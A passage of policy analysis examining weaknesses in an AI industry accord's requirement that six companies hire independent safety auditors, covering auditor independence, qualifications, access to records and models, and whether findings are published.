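The accord requires an independent auditor, but each company chooses its own. The December commitment is to "hire" one, so the company presumably pays as well. This is normal in accounting, but it gives an auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee a reason to be lenient. The accord provides none of the protections that reduce this problem for listed companies' accounts, where the law requires the audit, lets regulators inspect the auditors and makes the auditor's opinion public.

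The accord also sets no qualifications for the evaluators companies hire. A company could hire a specialist in testing AI models or a general consultancy that has never examined one. Good specialists may be hard to find in four weeks, since ARI warned in July that a private market for such checks would take years to develop. If six companies hire the same few organisations, those organisations may judge several competitors while earning most of their income from them.

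Nothing published by early December settles what the auditors may examine. To find out whether a monitoring system works, they would probably need its records, the models the company uses internally and staff who are free to speak. A company could offer a slide presentation instead and still say it had an auditor. The White House's December statement describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than the signed text's description of checking whether controls work as intended. The change may be deliberate or loose wording. An auditor who wants to look further could cite the statement, but a company that objects could cite the signed text.

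The findings will go to the board committee. Neither the four layers nor the December commitments require a company to publish the findings, share them with the task force or even announce that an auditor has found a serious fault. The public may therefore not know, even after the deadline, whether any of the six companies passed an audit.

OpenAI's November pilot with four outside assessors goes further than the accord requires, because it includes rules on access and publication. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators. Both companies could perhaps meet the December 31 auditor deadline with arrangements they already had, so the deadline matters more for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. If those four name auditors and describe what the auditors can see, the accord will have spread a practice that two companies had adopted on their own. If they announce only that they have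 hired someone, it will be hard to tell whether anything inside the companies has changed.
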